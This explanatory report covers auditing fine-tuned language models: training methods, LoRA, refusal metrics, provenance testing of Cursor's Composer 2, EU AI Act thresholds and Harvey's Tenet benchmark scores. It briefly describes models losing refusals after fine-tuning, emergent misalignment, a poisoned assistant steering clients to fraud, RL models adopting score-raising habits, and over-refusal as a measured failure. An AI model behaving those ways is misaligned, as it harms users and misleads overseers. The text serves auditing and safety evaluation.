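# Third-party fine-tuned models: how to find out what the fine-tuning changed, and how to fine-tune without losing safety behaviour

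## How a model is fine-tuned, and what each step can change

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data or new tasks. Building a large language model from scratch is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of a mid-sized one at about $2.75 million, and 47 of the 56 days of work went into the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. Most organisations that want a model for law, medicine or programming therefore fine-tune one that already works. The model they begin with is called the starting model, and whoever makes and supplies the fine-tuned model is the vendor.

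A buyer offered a fine-tuned model needs to know how it differs from the starting model. The vendor will usually describe the improvement it was aiming for, but training can also cause unintended changes. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that even harmless training data can make a model less ready to refuse dangerous requests.

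Fine-tuned models come from three kinds of supplier. Some companies sell specialised models as part of a product. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes one for legal work, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for programming. Training services such as Fireworks and Baseten, both of which worked with Harvey, run the training for customers who supply the task. Individuals and small groups also publish free fine-tunes on sites such as Hugging Face. The type of supplier largely determines who holds the training records. A training service's customer may own the data and the logs, while someone who downloads a free fine-tune gets the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and perhaps a page of description.

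### The starting model and the data

Much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from the starting model, including its general knowledge, languages and habits of refusing. The starting model can come from an unexpected source. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Developers should record the starting model's exact name and version, ideally with a cryptographic hash of the weight files. The hash is a short string that changes if any weight changes.

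Many papers call the model that fine-tuning starts from the "base model". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the term only for a model that has learned to predict text and has had no training as an assistant. Vendors usually start from a model that already follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Anyone who takes "base model" in the narrower sense and compares the vendor's product with the raw text predictor will credit the vendor with safety behaviour that the original developer put in.

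A starting model can itself be an earlier fine-tune. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces how the models in the Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI released with their data, code and logs, were built from one another. The institute started its Instruct model, which answers directly, from an early stage of its Think model, which reasons in writing first, and trained it on about 2.2 million more examples. What fine-tuning changed in such a model depends on which earlier model it is compared with.

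The next step is choosing the data. Examples teach the intended task and whatever else they have in common, such as tone, length or how often the answer declines. Even the choice among similar examples can affect the result. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) compares two runs that began from the same model and each drew 512,000 examples from the same pool. For one run, the developers analysed the model's mistakes and chose examples to fill the gaps they found. That run scored 1.5 points higher on average over eleven benchmarks, and 4.8 points higher on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. In the Olmo 3 work, IFEval scores for the same model varied by about 0.9 points across repeated evaluations, so the 4.8-point difference is probably more than noise.

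Vendors often have another model write the training examples, and the fine-tuned model can pick up that model's traits. Ettinger and colleagues generated many of their reasoning examples with two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and had to filter out answers that named other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million prompts (3.8%) in the first fine-tuning stage of their 32-billion-weight model were included for safety. A vendor's specialist dataset may have no safety prompts. A customer can ask for the dataset itself or, failing that, a list of its sources and filters and the name of any model that wrote part of it.

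### Four ways to train

*Continued pretraining* trains the model further on its original task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), using a large body of text from one field. It mainly adds knowledge. Raw text contains few examples of an assistant answering or declining a request, so this stage does little to maintain those behaviours.

*Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model requests paired with good answers and trains it to reproduce the answers. For a request x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

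L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. Every token counts equally. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that the model therefore has to absorb incidental details of the examples along with the useful part, because nothing in the data marks which is which.

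*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods move the model towards whatever the graders liked, which may include caution but also length or flattery.

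*Reinforcement learning* gives the model tasks and no model answers. The model writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The basic update follows the gradient

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · R(y) ],

where R(y) is the score of the whole attempt and E is the average over attempts. Many developers sample a group of attempts at each task and compare each score with the group's average. Since only the score counts, a model can pick up any habit that raises it or does not lower it. Cursor saw its model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and the company adds extra rewards when such habits appear.

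After supervised fine-tuning, an auditor can learn most of what happened from the dataset and the training settings. After reinforcement learning, an auditor can learn much less from a list of tasks, because the model wrote the answers it learned from. The auditor would need the scoring rules, the instructions to any model that did the scoring, and the saved attempts. The training method also affects how far research findings apply. Most controlled studies of safety use supervised fine-tuning on small open models, while Harvey and Cursor used reinforcement learning on very large ones.

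### LoRA, and why a small update can matter

With any of these methods a vendor can adjust all the weights or only a few. The most common way to train a few is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

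If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. Most software also multiplies BA by a constant. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the starting model when training begins.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. With rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so the vendor trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the full matrix has.

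LoRA trains only 0.8% as many numbers as the original matrix contains, but the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can change all 16.8 million weights. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour moved. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added matrices could store.

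Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, through a LoRA variant with only 13 adjustable numbers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, against 83% for supervised training with the same 13 numbers. The 76% baseline is somewhat uncertain, because the paper also quotes an earlier result of 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same test. In a more convincing second experiment with harder training problems, adjusting 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, which reached 55.2. The researchers raise the possibility that the small update worked partly because the model had already met relevant mathematics in pretraining. But a starting model also has other latent behaviour, some of it unwelcome. Earlier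 researchers used a rank-1 LoRA to produce "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave broadly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) revisits that setup on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and questions how robust the effect is.

LoRA does have one advantage for an auditor, because the vendor can supply its changes to the weights as a separate file. That file is an exact record of what training did to the weights, and removing it restores the starting model. It can also be small. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 at rank 4, changing only some of its matrices, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. If the vendor instead adds BA into W and ships a single set of weights, the recipient needs the original weights to recover the difference.

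### From training run to product

A training run saves many checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive moments, and the developer has to choose among them. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), then spent about half a day evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. The tests used to choose a checkpoint therefore shape the released model. A vendor that compares checkpoints only on legal or medical scores will not notice if the one it chooses is also the one that refuses least.

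The stopping point can also make a large difference. One model's safety score, where higher is better, was 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team released that version, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and got 83.6. Meanwhile, the score on AlpacaEval, which rates general chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. This is only one run, but the two checkpoints differed noticeably despite coming from the same recipe, so it is worth asking for the scores of rejected candidates.

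Some vendors then merge checkpoints by averaging their weights. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes saving 16 checkpoints, one every 100 steps, and trying many combinations. No training run produced the merged weights, so the training logs do not describe them, and tests of the individual checkpoints do not establish how the merged model behaves. Vendors also often compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. When two answers were almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model gives. The records for merging and compression are the merging recipe, the compression settings and a hash of the final files. Safety tests should use those final files.

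The model then goes into a harness, the software that provides its tools, prompts, file access and rules for when to stop. The harness includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Changing any part of the harness can alter the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Harvey, for example, changed both its harness and its model, so comparing the finished product with the starting model measures both changes together. Version histories of the prompt and tool settings record this step, if the vendor keeps them.

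The last step is serving, which usually means that customers use the model over the internet and never hold a copy. The provider can add filters, send some requests to a different model, or replace the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that such silent updates make earlier results impossible to reproduce, and they list proving which version gave an answer as an unsolved problem. Until that is solved, a customer can at least save every test request and answer with its date and the version label the provider reported.

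### Basic measures of safety behaviour

*Refusal rate* is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. *Over-refusal* is declining harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. *Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers as asked, often after the tester has disguised or reworded them.

Suppose a starting model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refuses 150. The refusal rate has dropped from 95% to 75%. Of the 50 requests that the fine-tuned model did not refuse, perhaps 30 got usable help and 20 got replies too muddled to use. The attack success rate is then 15% (30 of 200), not the 25% you would get by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%.

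A model that declines every request has a perfect refusal rate, so that rate should be reported alongside over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests. Seth and colleagues average refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and separately report refusals of benign requests that sound alarming. They also caution against treating a higher average as proof of safety.

When a test produces thousands of answers, testers usually use an LLM judge, a language model with grading instructions, to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. Judges make mistakes, and two judges can disagree about an answer that partly refuses and partly helps. Figures from before and after fine-tuning are comparable only if the same judge, with the same instructions, graded both models in the same harness.

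### What an evaluator can get access to

Each method of finding out what changed needs certain materials, and evaluators seldom have all of them.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Checking the stated starting model, data and tests for gaps | Whether the product matches the documents |
| Answers only | Measuring refusals, over-refusals and task performance | Shifts too small to alter an answer |
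| Token probabilities | Detecting those small shifts | What happens inside the model |
| Tuned weights | Repeatable tests on a fixed copy; study of its internals | Which features the starting model already had |
| Both sets of weights | Direct comparison of the two models, inside and out | Which training examples or rewards caused a difference |
| Data and training logs | Tracing a change to its likely source | Current behaviour, unless the evaluator also has the model |

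Token probabilities can show changes that don't appear in a model's replies. Suppose the chance that a model opens its reply with a refusal falls from 99% to 80% after fine-tuning. A tester who has the model always choose the most likely token will see the same refusal before and after, but one who can read the probabilities will see the drop in a single query.

The kinds of access in these rows do not always build on one another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an investigator may have weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompt. They give the example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm deploying it can search logs and prompts, while an outside regulator sees only its outputs. Only the model's provider can check whether poisoned fine-tuning data was the cause.

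People in the field describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use "grey-box" in different ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals, including token probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, with no view of the internals. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could mean either, so it is better to list the items to be provided. Charnock and colleagues also treat access, time and information about the model, such as its training data and internal test results, as three separate things. An evaluator who has the full weights for three days may learn less than one who sees only the model's answers but has a month.

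*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to query the system, since this yields evidence about the specific system under audit. A review of documents alone would not meet that standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that evaluators of the largest developers' models rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic training documentation. Free fine-tunes with published weights are easier to examine in this respect than commercial ones, provided the starting model is also public. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors must disclose what access they had, because readers cannot otherwise interpret the result.

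### Defensive fine-tuning

Defensive fine-tuning aims to teach a model a new task while keeping its safety behaviour. The vendor might mix refusal examples into the data, or add a term to the loss that penalises drifting away from the starting model on harmful requests. Seth and colleagues observe that only someone who controls the fine-tuning run can use such methods, so a buyer can demand defensive fine-tuning from a vendor but cannot apply it to a finished model.

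Another line of research, tamper-resistance, tries to make a starting model hard to retrain, so that someone who downloads it cannot easily remove its refusals. Seth and colleagues group this with defensive fine-tuning, and the techniques overlap, but defensive fine-tuning relies on a vendor who wants to preserve safety and may damage it by accident, while tamper-resistance is the original developer's protection against someone who wants to remove it. Success at one is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. A recipe that keeps a cooperative hospital's model safe does nothing to stop a stranger from using a different recipe.

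## What the vendor's documents and the law reveal

### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the company credited the model's quality to its first continued pretraining run and to later reinforcement learning. Cursor did not name the starting model, which was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

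A developer who posts as Fynn found this out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent the editor's network traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays what other software sends, and found a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, "0317" looks like a date, and "s515" looks like a training step. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

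Fynn concluded from the model's identifier that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". This was right about the starting model but missed the continued pretraining, which the identifier left out. An identifier is a name an engineer chose, and the vendor can change it in seconds. It is good evidence of a model's origin when the vendor did not expect anyone to see it, but it is little evidence of how much the training changed the model.

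Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, wrote in a post that Dataconomy reproduced that only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model came from the base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity, but Robinson's post refers to all the computing. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the starting model next time. Cursor kept that promise with Composer 2.5, which it also built on Kimi K2.5. (Harvey had named the starting model of its legal model without being caught out.)

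Moonshot responded that it was proud to provide the foundation, and that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the training service Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement quoted in full in Willison, 2026).

Kimi K2.5's public licence, as a user quoted it on Hacker News, lets anyone use the model commercially. But a product built on the model or a modified version of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface if it has more than $20 million in monthly revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is about eight times the threshold. Under the public licence alone, Cursor would have had to display the name. Robinson said that the company was complying through its partner, and a licensor can agree to other terms in a separate contract.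 Whether Cursor broke a condition therefore depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen. A customer who receives a fine-tuned model's weights should ask which licence came with them, because conditions like this one can pass to the customer.

Cursor then published a technical report in which it names the model it chose, Kimi K2.5, and two it passed over, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. Cursor compared the models on knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of edits to a file, and predicting Cursor's own private code. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on two of the three tests, but Cursor says it also considered efficiency on its own systems. None of the tests measured safety behaviour.

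The report describes the training in detail. Cursor trained the model further on text that was mostly code, gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning to all the weights. But the report does not state the total compute, so readers cannot check Robinson's figure of a quarter. It also names no data sources and includes no refusal tests.

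### Checking origin without the vendor's word

Composer 2's origin became public because Cursor left a label exposed. Without such a label, an investigator has to compare the product with the suspected starting model. The three main ways to do this require different kinds of access.

The quickest way to check whether a vendor's model was fine-tuned from a particular base model is to compare their tokenizers and configuration files. A tokenizer is the fixed table a model uses to cut text into tokens, and the configuration lists details such as the number of layers and the size of the matrices. Fine-tuning usually leaves both unchanged. Someone who can only query the model can still learn about its tokenizer if the service reports how many tokens each request used. They can send unusual strings, such as rare names or mixed scripts, and see which known tokenizer gives the same counts. A match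 suggests a shared origin but doesn't prove it, because developers often reuse another company's tokenizer or design for a model they train from scratch. Differences in the tokenizer or configuration are evidence against direct descent, unless the vendor replaced the tokenizer or removed layers.

Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers:

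cos(W, W′) = Σ wᵢw′ᵢ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖),

where wᵢ and w′ᵢ are the weights at the same position in the two models and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Identical matrices score 1. Two models trained separately from different random starting values usually score close to 0, because nothing makes a given position do the same job in both. For two unrelated matrices of 16.8 million random numbers centred on zero, chance alone gives a similarity of around 0.0002.

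The similarity remains detectable after a great deal of further training. If fine-tuning adds a change that is 5% of the original matrix's size and points in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. If the change is as large as the original matrix, the similarity is still 1/√2, or about 0.71. Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem than heavy training. Someone can reorder a model's internal units, and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, without changing any of its answers. A position-by-position comparison then fails, so a careful investigator first matches up the units or uses a measure that ignores their order. Either method requires both sets of weights, and Cursor offers Composer 2 only inside its own product.

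The remaining option is a statistical test that needs only the models' answers, such as the one described in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The tester sends many varied prompts to the suspect model, to the claimed parent and to a set of control models that are not its parent, then counts how often the suspect agrees with each. The result supports the claimed parentage if the suspect agrees with the claimed parent more often than with the controls, by a margin larger than chance would explain after correcting for the number of comparisons. The test uses controls instead of a fixed cut-off because the level of agreement depends on how heavily the vendor trained the model and for what task.

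Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect model agrees with the claimed parent on the next token 62% of the time, and with the closest control 45% of the time. Random variation in the gap between two such figures is about 2 percentage points, so a 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 46% and 45%, the paper would treat the result as inconclusive, which would not clear the vendor.

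The method relies on the paper's observation that fine-tuning usually makes limited changes to a model's outputs, which may not hold for a model like Composer 2. Cursor used about three times as much compute for its own training as had gone into the starting model, so Composer 2's outputs could resemble the starting model's much less. Cursor's product also adds its own prompts and tools to each request, which an outsider cannot remove and which would reduce the resemblance further.

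A test can also give a false alarm when two unrelated models answer alike because both vendors trained on text from the same third model. Closely related models are hard to tell apart too. For example, a test that links a product to the Kimi family may not show whether the vendor started from K2 or K2.5. The controls should therefore include models with the same tokenizer, models trained on text from the same third model, and earlier versions of the claimed parent. A buyer who commissions a test should ask for its error rates on models trained as heavily as the one in question.

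### Records worth requesting

Most buyers can avoid this investigation by asking for records before they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, providers must tell the companies that build on their models about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and architecture, and about the type, origin and preparation of its data. This is a useful minimum, but a buyer of a fine-tuned model needs more to distinguish the vendor's changes from what was there before. The table lists what to ask for, with Composer 2 as an example of how much a fairly open vendor discloses.

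| Record | Question it answers | What Cursor's technical report gives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's exact version, file hash and licence | What should the product be compared with, and what conditions come with it? | Names Kimi K2.5; no hash |
| Data sources and filters, including synthetic data and the model that wrote it | What might the examples have taught besides the task? | "Code-dominated" mix; no named sources |
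| Training method, settings and amount of computing | Which research applies, and which legal duties? | Method in detail; no computing total |
| Scoring rules, for reinforcement learning | Which habits did training reward? | Types of reward, and the formula that penalises long work |
| Merges and compression | Do the training logs describe the weights on sale? | Number formats used in training; no merge mentioned |
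| Evaluations, with the hash or version tested | Do the scores belong to the product on sale? | Coding scores; no refusal tests |

A vendor that answers "synthetic data" without naming the model that wrote it has left out the useful part.

Anyone with both the original and the tuned weights can check some of a vendor's claims about training. If the vendor states that it used LoRA at rank 16, subtracting each original matrix from the tuned one should leave a matrix of rank 16 or less, apart from rounding. Training all the weights would normally leave a difference of much higher rank. The check takes about an afternoon and can reveal that a vendor has described a heavy retraining as a light adjustment.

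The last row of the table goes out of date fastest. Cursor says on its *Composer* product page that it trains the model on live user interactions and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day, so a test report for "Composer" might describe a model that customers used for only a few hours. For a product like that, the contract should specify which changes require new tests, and the vendor should keep dated copies of the weights.

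### When EU law treats a fine-tuner as the provider

A regulator can demand records that a buyer can only request, if the relevant law covers the vendor. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, give an answer.

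Under the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. As an indicator of such a change it uses computing. If C₀ is the computing that went into the original model and Cₘ the computing for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

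Cₘ / C₀ > 1/3.

By Robinson's figures, Composer 2 is far above this threshold. A quarter of the total computing went into the starting model and three quarters into Cursor's training, so the ratio of Cursor's computing to the original is 3, nine times the threshold. Robinson's figures are approximate, but even if the starting model had accounted for half the total, the ratio would be 1, still three times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the computing to its additional training, which gives a ratio of 5.7, or 17 times the threshold.

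The rules apply only to general-purpose models, so crossing the line does not settle whether they cover Composer 2. The European Commission normally counts as general-purpose any model that generates text and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, but it allows exceptions for models that lack generality. Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is such an exception, pointing to Sanger's statement to Bloomberg, reported by The Decoder, that it was trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems". The argument would be stronger if testers found that Composer 2 had lost Kimi K2.5's general abilities, since training on code does not necessarily remove them.

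A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties in most cases. It must document the modification and the new training data, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. It does not have to redo the original developer's paperwork. If the EU classes the original model as posing systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the weights, as the full duties for such models require. The lighter duties do not expressly require adversarial testing. Vendors that release a fine-tune under a free and open licence are exempt from much of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

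Under the guidelines, a vendor that does not know C₀ and cannot estimate it compares its own computing with a third of 10²³ FLOP, or with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the starting model poses systemic risk.

### What a computing threshold catches and misses

Consider a vendor that adapts a model with 32 billion weights, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, by training a LoRA on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times over. That makes 30 million tokens. The guidelines note that computing is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, and the model is the same size in both cases, so the data alone gives a fair estimate of the ratio:

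Cₘ / C₀ ≈ 30 million / 15 trillion = 0.000002.

By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this run takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is more than 160,000 times higher, and the fallback threshold, a third of 10²³ FLOP, is more than 5,000 times higher. Yet the adapted model may well refuse less often than before, even if the training data was harmless.

One argument for the European Commission's compute threshold is that a vendor can estimate its computing before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against invoices. Because the threshold is relative, it also treats large and small models alike. The Commission adds that a heavy modification probably involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and that the original developer could not have foreseen its risks. It wants most fine-tuners to stay free of these duties, and a rule that covered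 every LoRA would produce more filings than anyone could read.

The threshold is a sensible way to decide who must file documents but a poor way to decide whose model needs a safety test, because it measures computing effort, and a small, well-targeted effort can undo safety training. The guidelines partly allow for this by calling the one-third figure "indicative" and making significant change the real test. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reads them as requiring a case-by-case assessment. On that reading, a small fine-tune that stripped a powerful model of its refusals could make its author a provider. But the FAQ describes modifiers as providers specifically when they pass one third. A vendor could reasonably rely on the FAQ, so in practice a light fine-tune will probably not make the vendor a provider, whatever it does to safety.

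### What has changed since 2025

Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ binds a court, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on both documents, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

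The main later change in the law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm DLA Piper notes that it keeps the rules on general-purpose models. It also does not amend the guidelines that contain the one-third test. A July 2026 briefing by another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates those guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later than the Commission's own page does. The later date is probably a mistake, but a vendor near the threshold should check for a revised version.

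The Omnibus matters more to vendors whose models are used in *high-risk* systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the makers of these systems and the suppliers of their models must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The duty does not depend on how much computing the fine-tuning used, so it can apply to the vendor of a light LoRA. It gives a bank or an employment agency a legal reason to insist on the records in the table. However, the high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems only from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products only from 2 August 2028.

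The United States has no federal statute that makes fine-tuners document or test their models in this way. General consumer law forbids deceptive marketing, which covers a false statement about a model's origin more clearly than silence about it. California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers companies that substantially modify a generative AI system offered to the public, and it expressly includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. These companies must publish a summary of their training data and state whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no computing threshold, so it can cover a LoRA too small to meet the EU's test, but it does not require the vendor to name the starting model or measure refusals. A second California law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶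 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model is among the most advanced, and few specialist vendors will come near it.

### Behaviour

If Cursor had supplied every record in the table except the evaluations, a customer would know where Composer 2 came from and how Cursor trained it, but not whether it declines to write ransomware as often as Kimi K2.5 does. The customer could not learn that from the training records, because models with similar records can behave differently, as the two Olmo 3 Think checkpoints from a single run did.

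Vendors' own evaluations often don't answer the question either. Cursor's results show refusals only from its competitors. OpenAI's safety filters blocked a handful of tasks in a programming benchmark, and Cursor scored each one as zero. Under that scoring, refusing less cannot lower a model's score and may raise it.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model's API or source code. A private buyer has no such power and needs a contract that grants the right to test the model.

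## Testing a vendor's performance claims

Vendors usually present a fine-tuned model's benchmark scores next to those of the starting model. The gap measures the effect of fine-tuning only if everything else was the same, including the harness, prompts, tools, judge and reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers). If the vendor also changed its harness, as Harvey did, a customer might get part of the gain without the new model.

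Write s(M, H) for the score of model M in test set-up H. Suppose a vendor tests its tuned model T in its own set-up V, and takes the score of the starting model S from a public leaderboard that uses set-up P. Then

s(T, V) − s(S, P) = [s(T, V) − s(S, V)] + [s(S, V) − s(S, P)].

The first bracket is what training added, and the second is the effect of the vendor's set-up on the untuned model's score. To separate them, a reader needs one more number, s(S, V), the untuned model's score in the vendor's set-up. Harvey published that number for one of the benchmarks it used to test Tenet, its legal model.

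### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey launched Tenet, a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, in August 2026, a month after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open model. Harvey trained it with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal matters. In each one, the model received a short request written as if by a law firm partner, a folder of client documents, and tools for searching and drafting. Kimi K2.6, acting as LLM judge, then checked the finished memo or contract against an average of about 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The reward depended mainly on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect result and a slight preference for shorter documents.

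Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA across the whole network, using about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, lawyers invented the mock disputes and case files and graded how well models reasoned through them. Harvey employed some of these lawyers and hired others through firms including Mercor, which also makes one of the benchmarks Harvey used.

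### APEX-Agents: harness or training?

That benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), has 480 tasks in simulated workplaces, 160 of them in corporate law. For a legal task, the model has to work through a collection of about 160 files, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, usually four or five in all.

Fireworks AI, which ran the training, reports that the pass rate on the legal tasks rose from 58.8% for Kimi K3 to 74.0% for Tenet, a gain of 15.2 points. But the two models ran in different harnesses. Kimi K3's score is the one Mercor published, from a harness in which models reach the files through a fixed set of tools. Tenet ran in Harvey's harness, where it could browse the files by typing commands. In an appendix, Harvey discloses that untuned Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness. The gain therefore splits as follows:

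- harness: 67.5 − 58.8 = 8.7 points
- training: 74.0 − 67.5 = 6.5 points

More than half of the published 15.2-point gain came from the harness. A law firm would get the full gain by choosing Harvey's product over Kimi K3 in Mercor's harness. If the firm could run Kimi K3 in a harness like Harvey's, switching to Tenet would add only 6.5 points.

Harvey says it used Mercor's published scores for every model except its own because Harvey's harness raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Anthropic's Fable 5 gained 7.7% in that harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2%. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* lists Fable 5 at 67.8%. If the 7.7% means percentage points and applies to that score, Fable 5 would reach about 75.5% in Harvey's harness, which would rank it slightly ahead of Tenet.

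The missing combination is Tenet in Mercor's harness. If it scored 70% there, training would add 11.2 points in Mercor's harness and 6.5 in Harvey's. A difference like this can arise when a harness and training fix the same weakness. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a weakness in Kimi K3. The model searched the simulated workplace's messages in only about 15% of runs, although it did much better on a task when it searched them. A vendor could train the model to search the messages or build a harness that shows them to it, but doing both would help little more than doing one.

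### The Legal Agent Benchmark: four scores for one model

Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has more than 1,200 tasks, some of which Harvey keeps private. Tenet completed 19.7% of the private tasks and Kimi K3 completed 10.8%, so Harvey could say that Tenet completed almost twice as many. Harvey ran Tenet itself but took Kimi K3's score from a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI. Other testers have since published quite different scores for the untuned Kimi K3.

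| Who tested untuned Kimi K3 on LAB | Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, first version | Close to Harvey's harness and grading | 10.8% |
| Vals AI, version 1.1 | The same, with corrected tasks and a repaired harness | 12.9% |
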